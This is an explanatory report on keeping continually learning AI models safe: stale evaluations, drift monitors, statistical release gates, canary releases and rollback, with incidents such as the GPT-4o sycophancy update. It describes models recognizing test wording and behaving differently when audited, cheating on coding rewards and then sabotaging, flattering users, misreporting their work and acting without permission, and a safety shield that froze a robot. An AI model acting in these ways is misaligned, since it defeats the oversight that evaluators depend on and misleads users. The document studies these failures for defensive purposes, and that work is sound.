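A safety evaluation covers one set of weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore argues that an evaluation is valid for only a limited time once a model learns in use. The initiative's three examples, about a hypothetical coding assistant, show how the original evaluation could become wrong without anyone attacking the system. The assistant might learn about exploits from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It might learn to give in when users object to a refusal, because most users who object are harmless. It might also learn to recognize the formal wording of safety tests and behave more cautiously when it sees that wording.

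Chan adds that today's evaluations and safety training are too expensive for developers to keep repeating. The model may also adapt to tests that are reused, especially if the results feed back into its learning.

How serious this is depends on the number of versions. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day. Composer has had at most about five a day, few enough to test each one. An offline release also makes the previous evaluation out of date, but the developer normally evaluates the new version before users get it.

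Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, agree that developers can't test every step of a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user, so they propose testing the course of its learning instead. Evaluators would let copies learn from simulated users over many sessions, pause the learning at intervals to test them, and use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how deployed copies will change. They acknowledge that this may fail, because small differences between copies could grow until prediction becomes impossible, as with long-range weather, and because a thousand harmless runs can't rule out a rare sequence of inputs that leads to harm. The one working forecast of this kind that they mention covers only changes within a single conversation.

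The three scenarios for the coding assistant are forecasts. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models. Researchers have measured how weight updates erode a model's refusals, but they did so in offline fine-tuning, not online adaptation.

A new evaluation can also miss a change in behavior. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a Qwen model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model behaved like one trained on correct advice until the harmful share passed three-quarters. With reasoning switched off, the same weights produced steadily worse behavior as the harmful share rose. A company that tested the model with reasoning on and later turned it off to save money would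 be running the model in a mode it had never tested.

### From changed habits to changed goals

Some researchers also expect continued learning to change a model's goals. A model that learns on the job learns whatever behavior is rewarded there, which in sales may include manipulation. An agent with a lasting memory might also reflect on its goals, replace them with simpler and broader ones, and carry these into later tasks. If many copies share a memory or weight updates, the new goals could spread to all of them.

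No experiment has yet followed a deployed model through such a process. The closest evidence is from narrow training that had broad side effects. Kaplan's review describes how Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, after which it gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training data presented it as educational. Such answers are often rare. In another study Kaplan cites, training nine open models on insecure code raised the rate from 0.07% to 0.68%. A result from MacDiarmid and colleagues is more worrying for systems that learn from rewards. Their model learned to cheat on its coding rewards and then misbehaved on six other evaluations, including one for sabotage.

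Side effects can also be trivial. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that brought up goblins more often after training rewarded a "Nerdy" personality.

These experiments show that training on one task can change a model's tendencies on others. They are much weaker evidence that a model would form a lasting goal of its own and pursue it across tasks.

### Ways to limit the damage

One safeguard is to limit how far the weights may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and to require a new evaluation when they reach the limit. But distance alone is a poor measure of danger, since a single small step ruined Bakman and colleagues' constructed models. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a better limit, which is a calculated region around the current weights where every possible model provably meets a stated requirement, such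 as a minimum accuracy on an old task. If an update lands outside the region, the system moves it back inside. The guarantee holds even if an attacker chose the data that caused the update.

So far this has been shown only on small problems, such as recognizing digits and detecting hate speech. The guarantee covers only the properties the developer specified, and it depends on having examples that represent the cases that matter. Each new requirement can also shrink the region, because an update has to satisfy all of them, and if the region is too small, the model can't learn.

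Repeated safety training has better evidence, because DER greatly reduced the damage in Alssum and colleagues' experiments. But the training has to cover the kind of work the model does. According to Kaplan, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model further safety training on chat conversations, and it then did well on chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind safe behavior survive each update. If a developer knew which 50 features of a model produced its refusals, checking those would be faster than trying thousands of requests, and might reveal damage before the model's behavior changed. The Initiative acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet, but simpler versions do. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*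 (2026) describes a monitor that tracks a model's internal activity along directions associated with particular traits. Kaplan reports that it separated harmful from harmless training almost perfectly, but detected the change at about the same time as tests of the model's answers, so it gave little early warning. It was more useful on Kaplan's own reasoning model, where the internal readings moved steadily while the answers still looked normal.

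Such monitors need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of closed models usually lack. They may also need regular adjustment. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests shifts during ordinary instruction training, with the largest shift early. A developer who keeps measuring along the old direction could misjudge whether the model's refusals have weakened.

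## Testing a candidate before it replaces the current policy

Bakman and colleagues showed that a model can pass safety tests before an update and fail them after it, so a gate requires the developer to test the updated version before releasing it. The protection this gives depends on how many test cases the developer can run, which also limits how often the policy can change.

### From a frozen candidate to a decision

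Recent proposals for gates share most of their steps:

1. The developer freezes the candidate. If it went on learning during the test, users would get a different version from the one that passed.
2. The developer fixes the metrics, the tolerances and the number of test cases before seeing any results, because it is easy to find a flattering measure afterwards.
3. The developer draws fresh test cases that nobody used to build or choose the candidate.
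4. The candidate and the incumbent attempt the same cases, so neither benefits from getting easier ones.
5. The developer accepts the candidate, rejects it or defers the decision.

Most updates are meant to improve one thing and leave the rest alone, so developers usually test everything else for non-inferiority. They look for evidence that the candidate is not worse than the current policy by more than a set tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is five percentage points. If the confidence interval for the candidate's success rate minus the current policy's runs from −3 to +4 points, the candidate passes. If it runs from −12 to −7, the candidate fails. If it runs from −8 to +6, the update could be harmful or good, so the developer defers the decision.

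Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call an update acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no worse on any other by more than a set tolerance. One of their examples is software that detects blocked arteries in brain scans, with 87% sensitivity (the share of blockages it finds) and 89% specificity (the share of clear scans it correctly passes). With a two-point tolerance, an update with 91% sensitivity and 88% specificity would be acceptable, but one with 95% and 80% would not, even if some hospitals would prefer it.

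Deferring a candidate leaves the current policy in place, as rejecting it does, but a deferred candidate may be good, and the developer may only need more test cases. The developer can't keep adding cases until the candidate passes, though, because each check gives a useless candidate another chance to pass by luck.

### Why a test set wears out

Reusing one test set for every update causes two problems. First, a useless candidate can pass by luck. If 20 useless candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Second, the developer learns something about the test set from each result, so later candidates can overfit to it.

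*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested small language-model agents that rewrote their own instructions. After each rewrite, the agent answered the same 40 problems and kept the change if its score went up, so one lucky answer, worth 2.5 points, could be enough to keep a useless change. In runs where no large improvement was available, the agents adopted 13 to 21 changes each, and 72–100% of these brought no gain on 120 separate problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The largest model lost none, although all the changes it adopted were useless. Most of its changes were therefore probably harmless, but each still replaced a tested version.

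ZayxShawn's alternative treats the test as a series of bets. The stake starts at 1. It grows by half whenever the candidate gets a problem right that the incumbent gets wrong, and halves in the reverse case. The developer adopts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer can check after every problem and stop early. With this rule, the agents adopted fewer than one change per run on average. When ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among the proposals, they adopted it and nothing else.

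The one-in-20 limit applies to each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could still produce five false acceptances. The limit also holds only if the problems are new to the candidate. The experiment reused the same 40 problems, and ZayxShawn gives no proof that this did no harm, only the good results.

A developer can reuse test data and still control the error rate, but with the simplest correction few good updates could pass. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), four of whose authors worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, considers a tester who reveals only whether each update passed. The developer's next update can depend on that answer, so ten successive tests have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations of update and history. Splitting a 5% error allowance equally among them leaves about 0.005% for each. The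 paper's procedures instead pass the allowance from an approved update on to later tests and use the similarity between successive versions. In its experiments, they controlled the error rate and approved substantially more good updates. They still need test data that represent the current population, so they don't help when the old test set no longer does.

### Twenty-five days of testing, or less than one

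Fresh cases avoid these problems, but someone has to run each one. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) calculates how many fresh cases a gate needs for a robot policy that learns one task after another. An update must improve performance on the new task by at least five points and must not reduce performance on any old task by more than five. Over all attempts, the chance that the gate accepts any update that breaks these requirements must stay below 5%. With two old tasks, each update requires three comparisons.

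In each trial, the candidate and a reference policy attempt the same task from the same starting position. The trial scores +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the reference does, and 0 if they get the same result. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, from −1 to 1. To show that an old task is within the tolerance ε, it needs

n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2m/a)

trials, where m is the number of comparisons and a is this attempt's share of the error allowance. The shares shrink with each attempt so that they add up to 5%, and the first is about 3%. With m = 3 and ε = 0.05, n is 4,229, even if the candidate behaves exactly as before on the old tasks.

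Ma and Wu need far fewer trials because they count wins and losses separately. If the candidate lost more than 5% of trials, the chance of seeing no loss in 117 trials would be below 0.95¹¹⁷, or about 0.25%. That is within the error allowance, so 117 trials without a disagreement are enough to pass the candidate on an old task.

Each trial takes two test episodes, one per policy, so the three comparisons need 25,374 episodes with the range-based bound and 702 with paired disagreements. At 1,000 episodes a day, testing takes about 25 days with the range-based bound and less than a day with paired disagreements. A team using the range-based bound could safely release at most about 14 updates a year, however fast it trained them.

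The figure of 117 is a best case. If the candidate and the reference disagreed in 10% of trials, with wins and losses equally common, each comparison would need roughly 650 trials for an even chance of passing. Three comparisons would then take about four days. Proving that the new task has improved can also take longer than proving that an old one hasn't changed. Testing requires more episodes as the policy becomes able to do more. By the eighth attempt, with ten comparisons, the two methods need 4,440 and 170,380 episodes.

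A team testing software can run many episodes at once, so money limits its testing more often than time does, but the limit still matters. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) of JPMorgan Chase designed a coding agent that would put each change to its own instructions and tools through a statistical gate, but left the gate out of the live runs because it took too long. The agent's other mechanisms raised the number of solved tasks from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one underlying model and from 29 to 34 with another.

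### The gate that stopped learning

Ma and Wu also compared gated and ungated learning in simulation. Their simulated robot pushes objects to a target distance in a single move. It starts with two tasks and is then given eight more, with at most one update for each. The gates could use 2,000 test episodes per update, and they ran every rule 32 times.

| Rule | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success, all ten tasks |
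|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Train on the new task only, no gate | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% |
| Train on new and old data, no gate | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Range-based gate | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Paired-disagreement gate | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% |

A rule misses an opportunity when at least one candidate available in a round meets every requirement but the rule adopts none that do. The better gate never accepted an update that failed a requirement, but it missed 60.4% of its opportunities. Replaying old data without a gate did best, although 5.9% of its updates failed a requirement. All of those updates improved the new task too little, and none damaged an old task.

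The published settings explain most of the gate's failures. Every accepted update adds a task to protect, so the same 2,000 episodes have to cover more comparisons:

| Update | Comparisons | Trials available for each | Trials needed if old tasks are unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 333 | 117 |
| 2 | 4 | 250 | 150 |
| 3 | 5 | 200 | 170 |
| 4 | 6 | 166 | 185 |

After three acceptances, the gate could no longer pass any candidate, however good. Three out of eight is 37.5%, which matches the result almost exactly. In a separate test where every gate judged the same candidates, the paired gate missed only four of 233 opportunities when it had 20,000 episodes per update. A fixed testing budget therefore slows a learner that keeps gaining abilities and eventually stops it, unless the team drops protection for some old abilities or finds a way to check them with less testing.

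Replay's perfect score may not carry over to harder settings. The simulated policy was told which task it was facing, had a separate adjustable number for each task, and could store every demonstration it had seen. Replay therefore never damaged an old task, and a gate would have added testing without preventing any harm. A large neural network shares its weights among tasks and can't replay everything it has learned. Harmful updates would be more common, making a gate more valuable, but the candidate and current policies would also differ more often, so the gate would require more testing. When the simulated policy trained only on the new task, 251 of 256 updates damaged an old skill, which is the kind of harm a gate is meant to prevent.

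### When the evaluator is wrong

These calculations assume that the test classifies successes and failures correctly. A robot either moves the object to the target or doesn't, but a chatbot's answers need a judge, often another language model, and an update can raise the judge's scores without improving the answers. New test cases don't fix this. In a second simulation, Ma and Wu used a learned physics model, which was wrong for large movements, to search for good actions. After 256 tries, the predicted success rate was about 41 percentage points above the true one, whether the model scored each try on the same targets or on new ones.

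Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, adds a second measurement to deal with a biased evaluator. On a separate sample of cases, both the everyday evaluator and a trusted reference procedure, such as a panel of human judges, score the candidate and the policy it is compared with. The gap between them shows how much the evaluator flatters this particular candidate. The gate then uses

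cautious estimate of the true gain = lower bound on the measured gain − upper bound on the flattery.

If the evaluator shows a gain of at least 12 points but may overstate it by up to 20, the cautious estimate is a loss of 8 points, and the candidate doesn't pass. The developer has to repeat the calibration for every candidate, because each may differ in style or format in ways that affect the judge's scores.

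With a 5% allowance, there is at most a 5% chance that the gate ever accepts a candidate that lacks a meaningful gain on a main objective or falls too far on a protected ability, no matter how many candidates it tests. The harm budget in Zhou and colleagues' schedules instead limits the expected number of bad updates. The gate's guarantee requires independent fresh cases, a calibration sample from the same population as the test, and a reference procedure that measures the right thing.

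Lonkar tested the method only on simulated scores, not on an agent. Each of 3,000 simulated projects had ten candidates, and the harmful ones lowered true performance by 10 points. When the evaluator overstated every candidate's gain by 25 points, a gate without calibration accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 projects, while the calibrated gate accepted none. When the overstatement was 10 points, neither gate accepted a harmful candidate, because those candidates appeared to gain nothing. But when the overstatement was only 5 points in the calibration cases and 25 points in the actual test, the calibrated gate accepted a harmful candidate in every project. A developer who calibrates on easy cases and tests on hard ones could make this mistake without noticing.

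These tests need a lot of data. The developer needs 16,913 test cases and 67,651 calibration cases for a candidate that beats its threshold by 10 points to be almost sure of passing one of three tests. At 1,000 cases a day, one test would take 85 days for the first candidate and 232 days for the 100th. Lonkar uses the range-based bound, so methods that exploit rare disagreements could probably cut these numbers a lot. Even so, the calibration cases may need human judges, who are slower than any automated test.

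### Small losses that add up

A candidate can pass a non-inferiority test while being slightly worse than the current policy. If the tolerance is two points and the developer compares each release only with the one before, performance could fall 20 points over ten releases without any of them failing the test. Drug regulators call this bio-creep, and Feng, Emerson and Simon found that it happened regularly in simulations of simple approval rules for medical software. Rules that also compared candidates with earlier approved versions, and limited the rate of bad approvals over time, greatly reduced bio-creep without blocking many more good updates. The British regulator is worried about the same kind of loss from series of small recalibrations.

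Comparing every candidate with the original version stops the slide below the starting point, but it doesn't protect later gains. Ma and Wu give the example of a skill that rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. The last version passes because it is within five points of the first. Their gate replaces the stored reference with the new version whenever a test shows that the new version is at least as good.

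Lonkar allows more flexibility and keeps a running account of the possible loss. Protected abilities are tested against a fixed reference with tolerance ε, and replacing that reference requires its own test with tolerance ρ. After K replacements, the current policy can be worse than the original by at most

ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K.

If ε is two points and four replacements add one point each, the total loss can't exceed six points. The losses can be added this way only if every test measures the same ability on the same population, which isn't the case if the population drifts between tests.

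### Comparing answers instead of outcomes

Some developers can't wait for outcomes at all. The lender needs a year to learn whether recent borrowers repaid, but it can check immediately whether a new scorer treats them differently from the old one. Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, turn this kind of comparison into a gate. The developer keeps some past inputs, called anchors, out of training and runs both versions on them. For each anchor, the gate measures how far the new output probabilities q have moved from the old ones p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

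D = Σ p ln(p/q).

The divergence on every anchor has to stay within a budget. With two possible answers and a budget of 0.05, an answer's probability can fall from 90% to about 78%. If the full update goes over budget, the developer tests smaller steps from the old weights toward the new ones and uses the largest that passes.

The guarantee for the anchors themselves is simple arithmetic. To extend it to other inputs, the developer has to assume that every input worth protecting lies within a distance r of some anchor, and that the divergence changes by at most L per unit of distance. The divergence on any protected input is then at most the budget plus L × r. Ariq and Shahid didn't estimate r or L in their experiment, so it tests only the check on the anchors. Rare, dangerous situations are also the most likely to have no anchor nearby.

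The guarantee weakens quickly for agents that take many steps, because small changes at each step can add up. With a divergence of 0.05 per step, the bound on the change in average reward reaches its maximum after 40 steps, so it is uninformative for longer tasks.

The only experiment trained a model to recognize activities such as walking from phone motion sensors, using data from five groups of people in turn. Without a gate, the model finished at 93.04% accuracy, with 1.01 points of forgetting on earlier groups. The gate eliminated forgetting but lowered accuracy to 88.48%. A model that stopped learning after the first group scored 84.42%, so the gate removed about half of the benefit of continued learning to prevent a loss of one point. Replay without a gate reached 93.17%. Ariq and Shahid didn't test the method on a language model or an agent.

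The gate blocks good changes as well as bad ones. If drift has made the old answers wrong, the anchors preserve those errors. A lender could use this kind of check to find which applicants a new scorer treats differently and investigate why, but the check can't show that the new scores are better.

### Separate tests for failures and successes

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that rewrite the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Such an agent usually learns from tasks it failed, so the obvious danger is that fixing those breaks others. Their two-gate rule measures the two effects separately. Let Z be the share of tasks the current agent fails, G the contribution of improved failures to the overall score, and C the average change, up or down, on tasks that it already handled. Then

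overall gain ≥ G − (1 − Z)C.

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks and a rewrite raises its success on those by 20 points, so G is 8 points. If its results on the other 60% change by 5 points on average, they lower overall success by at most 3 points, so the overall gain is at least 5 points. The rule accepts a rewrite only if the estimated G is large enough, the estimated C is small enough, and the guaranteed gain remains positive after allowing for sampling error. This keeps the probability of accepting a rewrite that gains less than the guarantee below a chosen limit, and the guaranteed gains of successive updates add up.

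The proof assumes that the mix of user tasks stays fixed whatever the agent does, and that the reward measures what users value. The developer also has to collect new reference data after each accepted update, because the new agent fails on different tasks.

The rule can't approve a candidate once the current agent's score is high enough, because it counts every change on successful tasks as a possible loss. If tasks are either passed or failed and C may be up to 10 points, no candidate can qualify to replace an agent that already passes 91% of its tasks, since fixing every remaining failure would gain only 9 points. Cai and colleagues give an alternative rule that counts only measured losses and can approve improvements at higher scores. They also prove that with any testing method, as the agent approaches a perfect score and the possible gains shrink, the number of test runs needed to confirm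 a gain grows, in the worst case, at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap.

Unlike Lonkar's calibrated gate and the anchor check, this proposal comes with an experiment on working agents. Agents built on a small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, generated 288 rewrites for data-science programming tasks. A related rule, applied to results from 48 validation tasks, required confidence in both the gain on failures and the limit on losses. Only two passed, though 95 met the target in a later audit that ran each agent three times on 56 other tasks.

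The 93 lost updates may not all have been good. The audit figures were noisy, and the target allowed an average change of up to 50 points on tasks that the agent had previously solved, so a rewrite could meet it and still make the agent worse overall. But at least one good rewrite was lost. It raised successful audit runs from 56 to 89 out of 168. Its estimated contribution on the validation tasks was 14.6 points, well above the required five, but with only 48 tasks the lower bound was 3.8.

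### What no gate can test

A gate can't catch a decline in an ability that nobody measures. Even when an ability is measured, the average score can hide rare disasters. If a candidate completes 3,000 tests without a particular failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be one in 1,000. At Tab, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, that would mean more than 400,000 failures daily. Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for the worst outcomes, such as permissions that a candidate can't exceed whatever its average score.

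Passing a gate also doesn't guarantee how a candidate will perform for future users. Ma and Wu explicitly exclude future drift from their guarantee. Cai and colleagues can subtract the effect of drift from the guaranteed gain, but only with a known limit on how much the mix of tasks has changed. The loan scorer's test cases with complete outcomes are at least a year old when the test is run, so some drift has already happened before the candidate is released.

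Every method here treats the test runs as a fair sample of how the candidate will behave in use. If the candidate recognizes a test and behaves differently in it, more trials only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Ariq and Shahid state that their check offers no defense against a candidate that detects auditing. Using real past requests as test cases removes some of the clues that reveal a test, but an agent also needs an environment to act in. Cassano remarks that models sometimes notice a fake environment, which suggests that coding agents can already find the remaining clues.

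## Gradual release, monitoring and rollback

A candidate that passes every gate can still be harmful, so many developers give it to a few users first, which is called a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for software engineers, defines this as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it there. The part with the candidate is the canary, and the part that keeps the incumbent is the control. The two should run at the same time because usage changes over time. If a team releases on Monday and compares the results with Sunday's, it is partly measuring the difference between a workday and a weekend.

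If the candidate fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, the service's overall error rate rises by only one percentage point. The small share of traffic limits the damage but makes it easy to miss, so the team has to count errors separately for each version.

For an agent, the share of traffic is a poor measure of exposure, because one agent that can delete records may do more harm than a thousand that only summarize them. Lonkar lists other limits, such as which tools a candidate may use, how many times it may use them and what data it may read. If an agent can change records, the developer may need to restrict it to proposing actions, or have a person approve each one. OpenAI limited both users and abilities when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations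 got the model first, and only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest cybersecurity abilities.

The team should decide before the release which results will stop it and who has the authority to stop it. Google recommends a few measures, perhaps no more than a dozen. If 12 independent measures each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless candidate would set off at least one of them 46% of the time. Staff who see many false alarms start ignoring them. Lonkar adds that the candidate must stay frozen during the canary, as it did during the offline test. A policy that updates after every example therefore can't have an ordinary canary release.

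### Harm before detection

The harm that a bad release does before the team removes it is roughly

share of users exposed × harm per hour at full exposure × hours to detect and restore.

Suppose a coding assistant handles 100,000 tasks an hour. The incumbent fails on 10% of them and the candidate on 12%, so a full release would cause 2,000 extra failures an hour. The team needs about 1,800 tasks under the candidate to detect the difference, by the rule of thumb used earlier for comparing two versions. Confirming the problem and restoring the incumbent then takes five hours.

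| Share exposed | Time to reach 1,800 tasks | Extra failures before detection | Extra failures in the next five hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 minutes | 36 | 100 | 136 |
| 5% | 22 minutes | 36 | 500 | 536 |
| 100% | 1 minute | 36 | 10,000 | 10,036 |

The third column is the same in every row because a smaller canary does less harm per hour but takes proportionally longer to produce the evidence. It reduces total harm only during the time that doesn't depend on the amount of data, when people are interpreting the alarm and switching versions, or when symptoms are slow to appear. In practice, that time is usually most of the total. The last row is optimistic, since a full release leaves no control group to compare with.

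The time needed for a canary limits how often a policy can change. Google strongly advises running only one at a time, so a team that releases 20 times a day has to keep each one short. A canary also has to last at least as long as one task, so a coding agent whose tasks take eight hours needs a canary longer than Composer's five-hour release cycle. According to *Canary Release*, a canary should finish within minutes or hours, whereas an A/B test can take days to reach statistical significance. A short canary is therefore good at catching crashes and failed requests but may miss a slight decline in quality.

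The lender gets little from a canary release. If it uses the new loan scorer for 5% of applicants, it still has to wait 12 months for the first complete outcomes, and it can't take back the loans made in the meantime. It can quickly check approval rates and early missed payments, but these would reveal only a large error, not a modest loss of accuracy.

The canary and control groups can also affect each other. A user may get an answer from the candidate, then base a request on it that goes to the incumbent. Lyft's switchback tests dealt with a similar problem by switching a whole region from one algorithm to the other.

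### Small exposures that lasted for weeks

A fault that affects a small share of requests can do a lot of harm if nobody notices it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that, from August 5, 2025, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Over the next 24 days, this was equivalent to misrouting every request for about 4.6 hours. A routine change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4. By then, about 30% of the people using Claude Code, its coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

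The three bugs were in the infrastructure, not the policy, but Anthropic's account explains why monitoring can miss either kind of fault. Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and deploys to small canary groups first. Its evaluations didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs also affected different users at different rates, so the complaints contradicted each other. Privacy rules kept engineers from looking at many of the failed conversations.

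Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a second episode, which began with changes that look minor. One was a two-sentence instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression, and Anthropic released the instruction on April 16, 2026. After users complained, Anthropic tested the instructions line by line on a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. It removed the instruction on April 20. Two earlier changes had lasted 34 and 15 days, overlapping for 12. Each of the three changes affected different traffic on a different schedule, so the problem again looked like a general decline. This supports Google's advice to run one canary at a time. The episode also shows that even a readable update needs a gradual release, because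 nobody foresaw the instruction's effect even though everyone involved could read it.

Anthropic said it would add gradual rollouts and soak periods for changes that might reduce the quality of Claude's work. During a soak period, a change stays in limited use for a set time before wider release.

### A gate and a drop detector on the same robot

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared stopping a bad version before release with detecting it afterwards. They used a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg into a hole, and retrained its skills for 13 rounds in each of four runs. In three rounds of each run, they damaged the candidate version by adding random noise to its parameters, which made 12 bad versions in all.

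The gate ran the candidate and the incumbent for 30 fresh episodes each and rejected the candidate if its average reward was more than 10% lower. It rejected all 12 bad versions. The researchers point out that this result was almost guaranteed, because they had calibrated the noise to cause losses well above the gate's limit. The damaged versions lost between 16.0% and 36.4% of their reward, so one could pass only if chance variation in the test episodes hid at least six percentage points of the loss. These results do not show whether the gate would catch a regression of 11%, and it is designed to tolerate one of 5%.

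The gate also rejected 22.5% of the candidates that the researchers hadn't damaged, which is a more informative result. Some of these rejections may have been right, since ordinary training can also make a skill worse, but nobody checked which candidates were real improvements. The rate was zero in two of the runs and 40% and 50% in the others.

The detector let every candidate go live, then restored the previous version if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught nine of the 12 bad versions and raised no false alarms. All three misses came in one run, where the drops were 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%, all below the 15% threshold. The misses therefore reflect the researchers' choice of threshold, and a skill that degrades a little less than average may go undetected every time. The detector also acts only after users have had the bad version. In this arm, reward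 fell by an average of 17.6% when a damaged version went live.

Like a release gate, this detector can miss small losses that accumulate over successive releases. If each release were 5% worse than the last, reward would always be about 10% below the median of the previous three releases, because the median falls too. The detector would never fire unless it also compared each release with a fixed reference.

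A developer who can run both a gate and a detector should do so. The gate stops most large regressions before they reach users, but here it requires 60 extra test episodes per round. The detector catches some of the regressions that the gate missed or couldn't have tested for.

#### The shield that stopped the robot

Qin and colleagues also report a failure of their own monitoring. Their safety shield checked every action and blocked unsafe ones. On five single-arm tasks, it removed 98–100% of safety violations, but mostly by replacing the robot's whole action with zero on at least 98% of steps, so the robot barely moved and had little chance to break the rules. A forbidden zone had been configured in the middle of the workspace, and a safety margin widened it from a 10-centimeter square to a 26-centimeter one. On the two-armed task, where the shield watched only one arm, it removed just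 35% of violations.

No task succeeded with the shield on, but this alone is weak evidence because four of the six tasks used untrained policies and only one task ever succeeded without the shield (in 2% of episodes). The blocked actions are clearer evidence. The original evaluation counted violations, blocked actions and computing time but not completed tasks, so none of its measures could get worse when the robot stopped.

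Release monitoring that tracks only harm can miss a policy that has stopped being useful. A chatbot that refuses every request will generate no harmful answers, and a code-completion model that suggests nothing will have no rejected suggestions. Every stopping rule based on harm therefore also needs a measure of useful work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, was a failure of periodic offline recalibration, since OpenAI had trained it offline and tested it before release. The update combined the new reward from users' ratings with changes meant to improve the model's use of memory and the freshness of its data, among others. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

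The offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. Safety evaluations tested mainly for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI tracked problems such as deception, but mostly to follow progress rather than to block a launch. The only doubts came from some of the experts who tried the model by hand, and these included concerns about its changed tone and style.

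OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its deployment tests measured it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the testers' impressions against favorable test results. It chose to launch and later called this "the wrong call". The testers had noticed a real problem but had no power to stop the release.

The A/B test was effectively a canary release, with limited exposure and a control group. Because it measured approval, adding users would only have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. A longer test might have helped, since OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

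The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints from users that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. By Sunday, feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which greatly reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

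In the formula above, the share exposed was close to 100% for about four days, in a product with 500 million weekly users. Changing the prompt lowered the harm per hour during the slower rollback, which is a good reason to have a quick partial remedy ready. Limiting the release to a tenth of users for the first weekend would have cut the exposure by about 90%, provided that the smaller number of complaints had still been enough to reveal the problem.

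Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating problems with deception, personality and other behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It added sycophancy tests to its deployment process, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an opt-in trial phase for users to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

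In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior, as Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model was less likely to give up on difficult work, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission. The report doesn't link the decision to the 2025 changes, but those changes called for decisions of this kind. Cancelling the release was also far less disruptive than a rollback, because no users depended on the model yet.

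### What rollback can't undo

Restoring the incumbent stops new harm from the candidate, but some of its effects remain.

Restoring an agent's old weights doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or making a payment. Lonkar recommends planning compensating actions, such as a refund or a correction in the affected records, and identifying irreversible actions before the candidate gets permission to take them. The team can require human approval for the irreversible ones. Delaying actions can also work. If the coding assistant in the example above also made payments, holding each one for seven hours would cover the 108 minutes that a 1% canary needs for detection and the five hours for restoration, so the team could cancel nearly all the bad payments.

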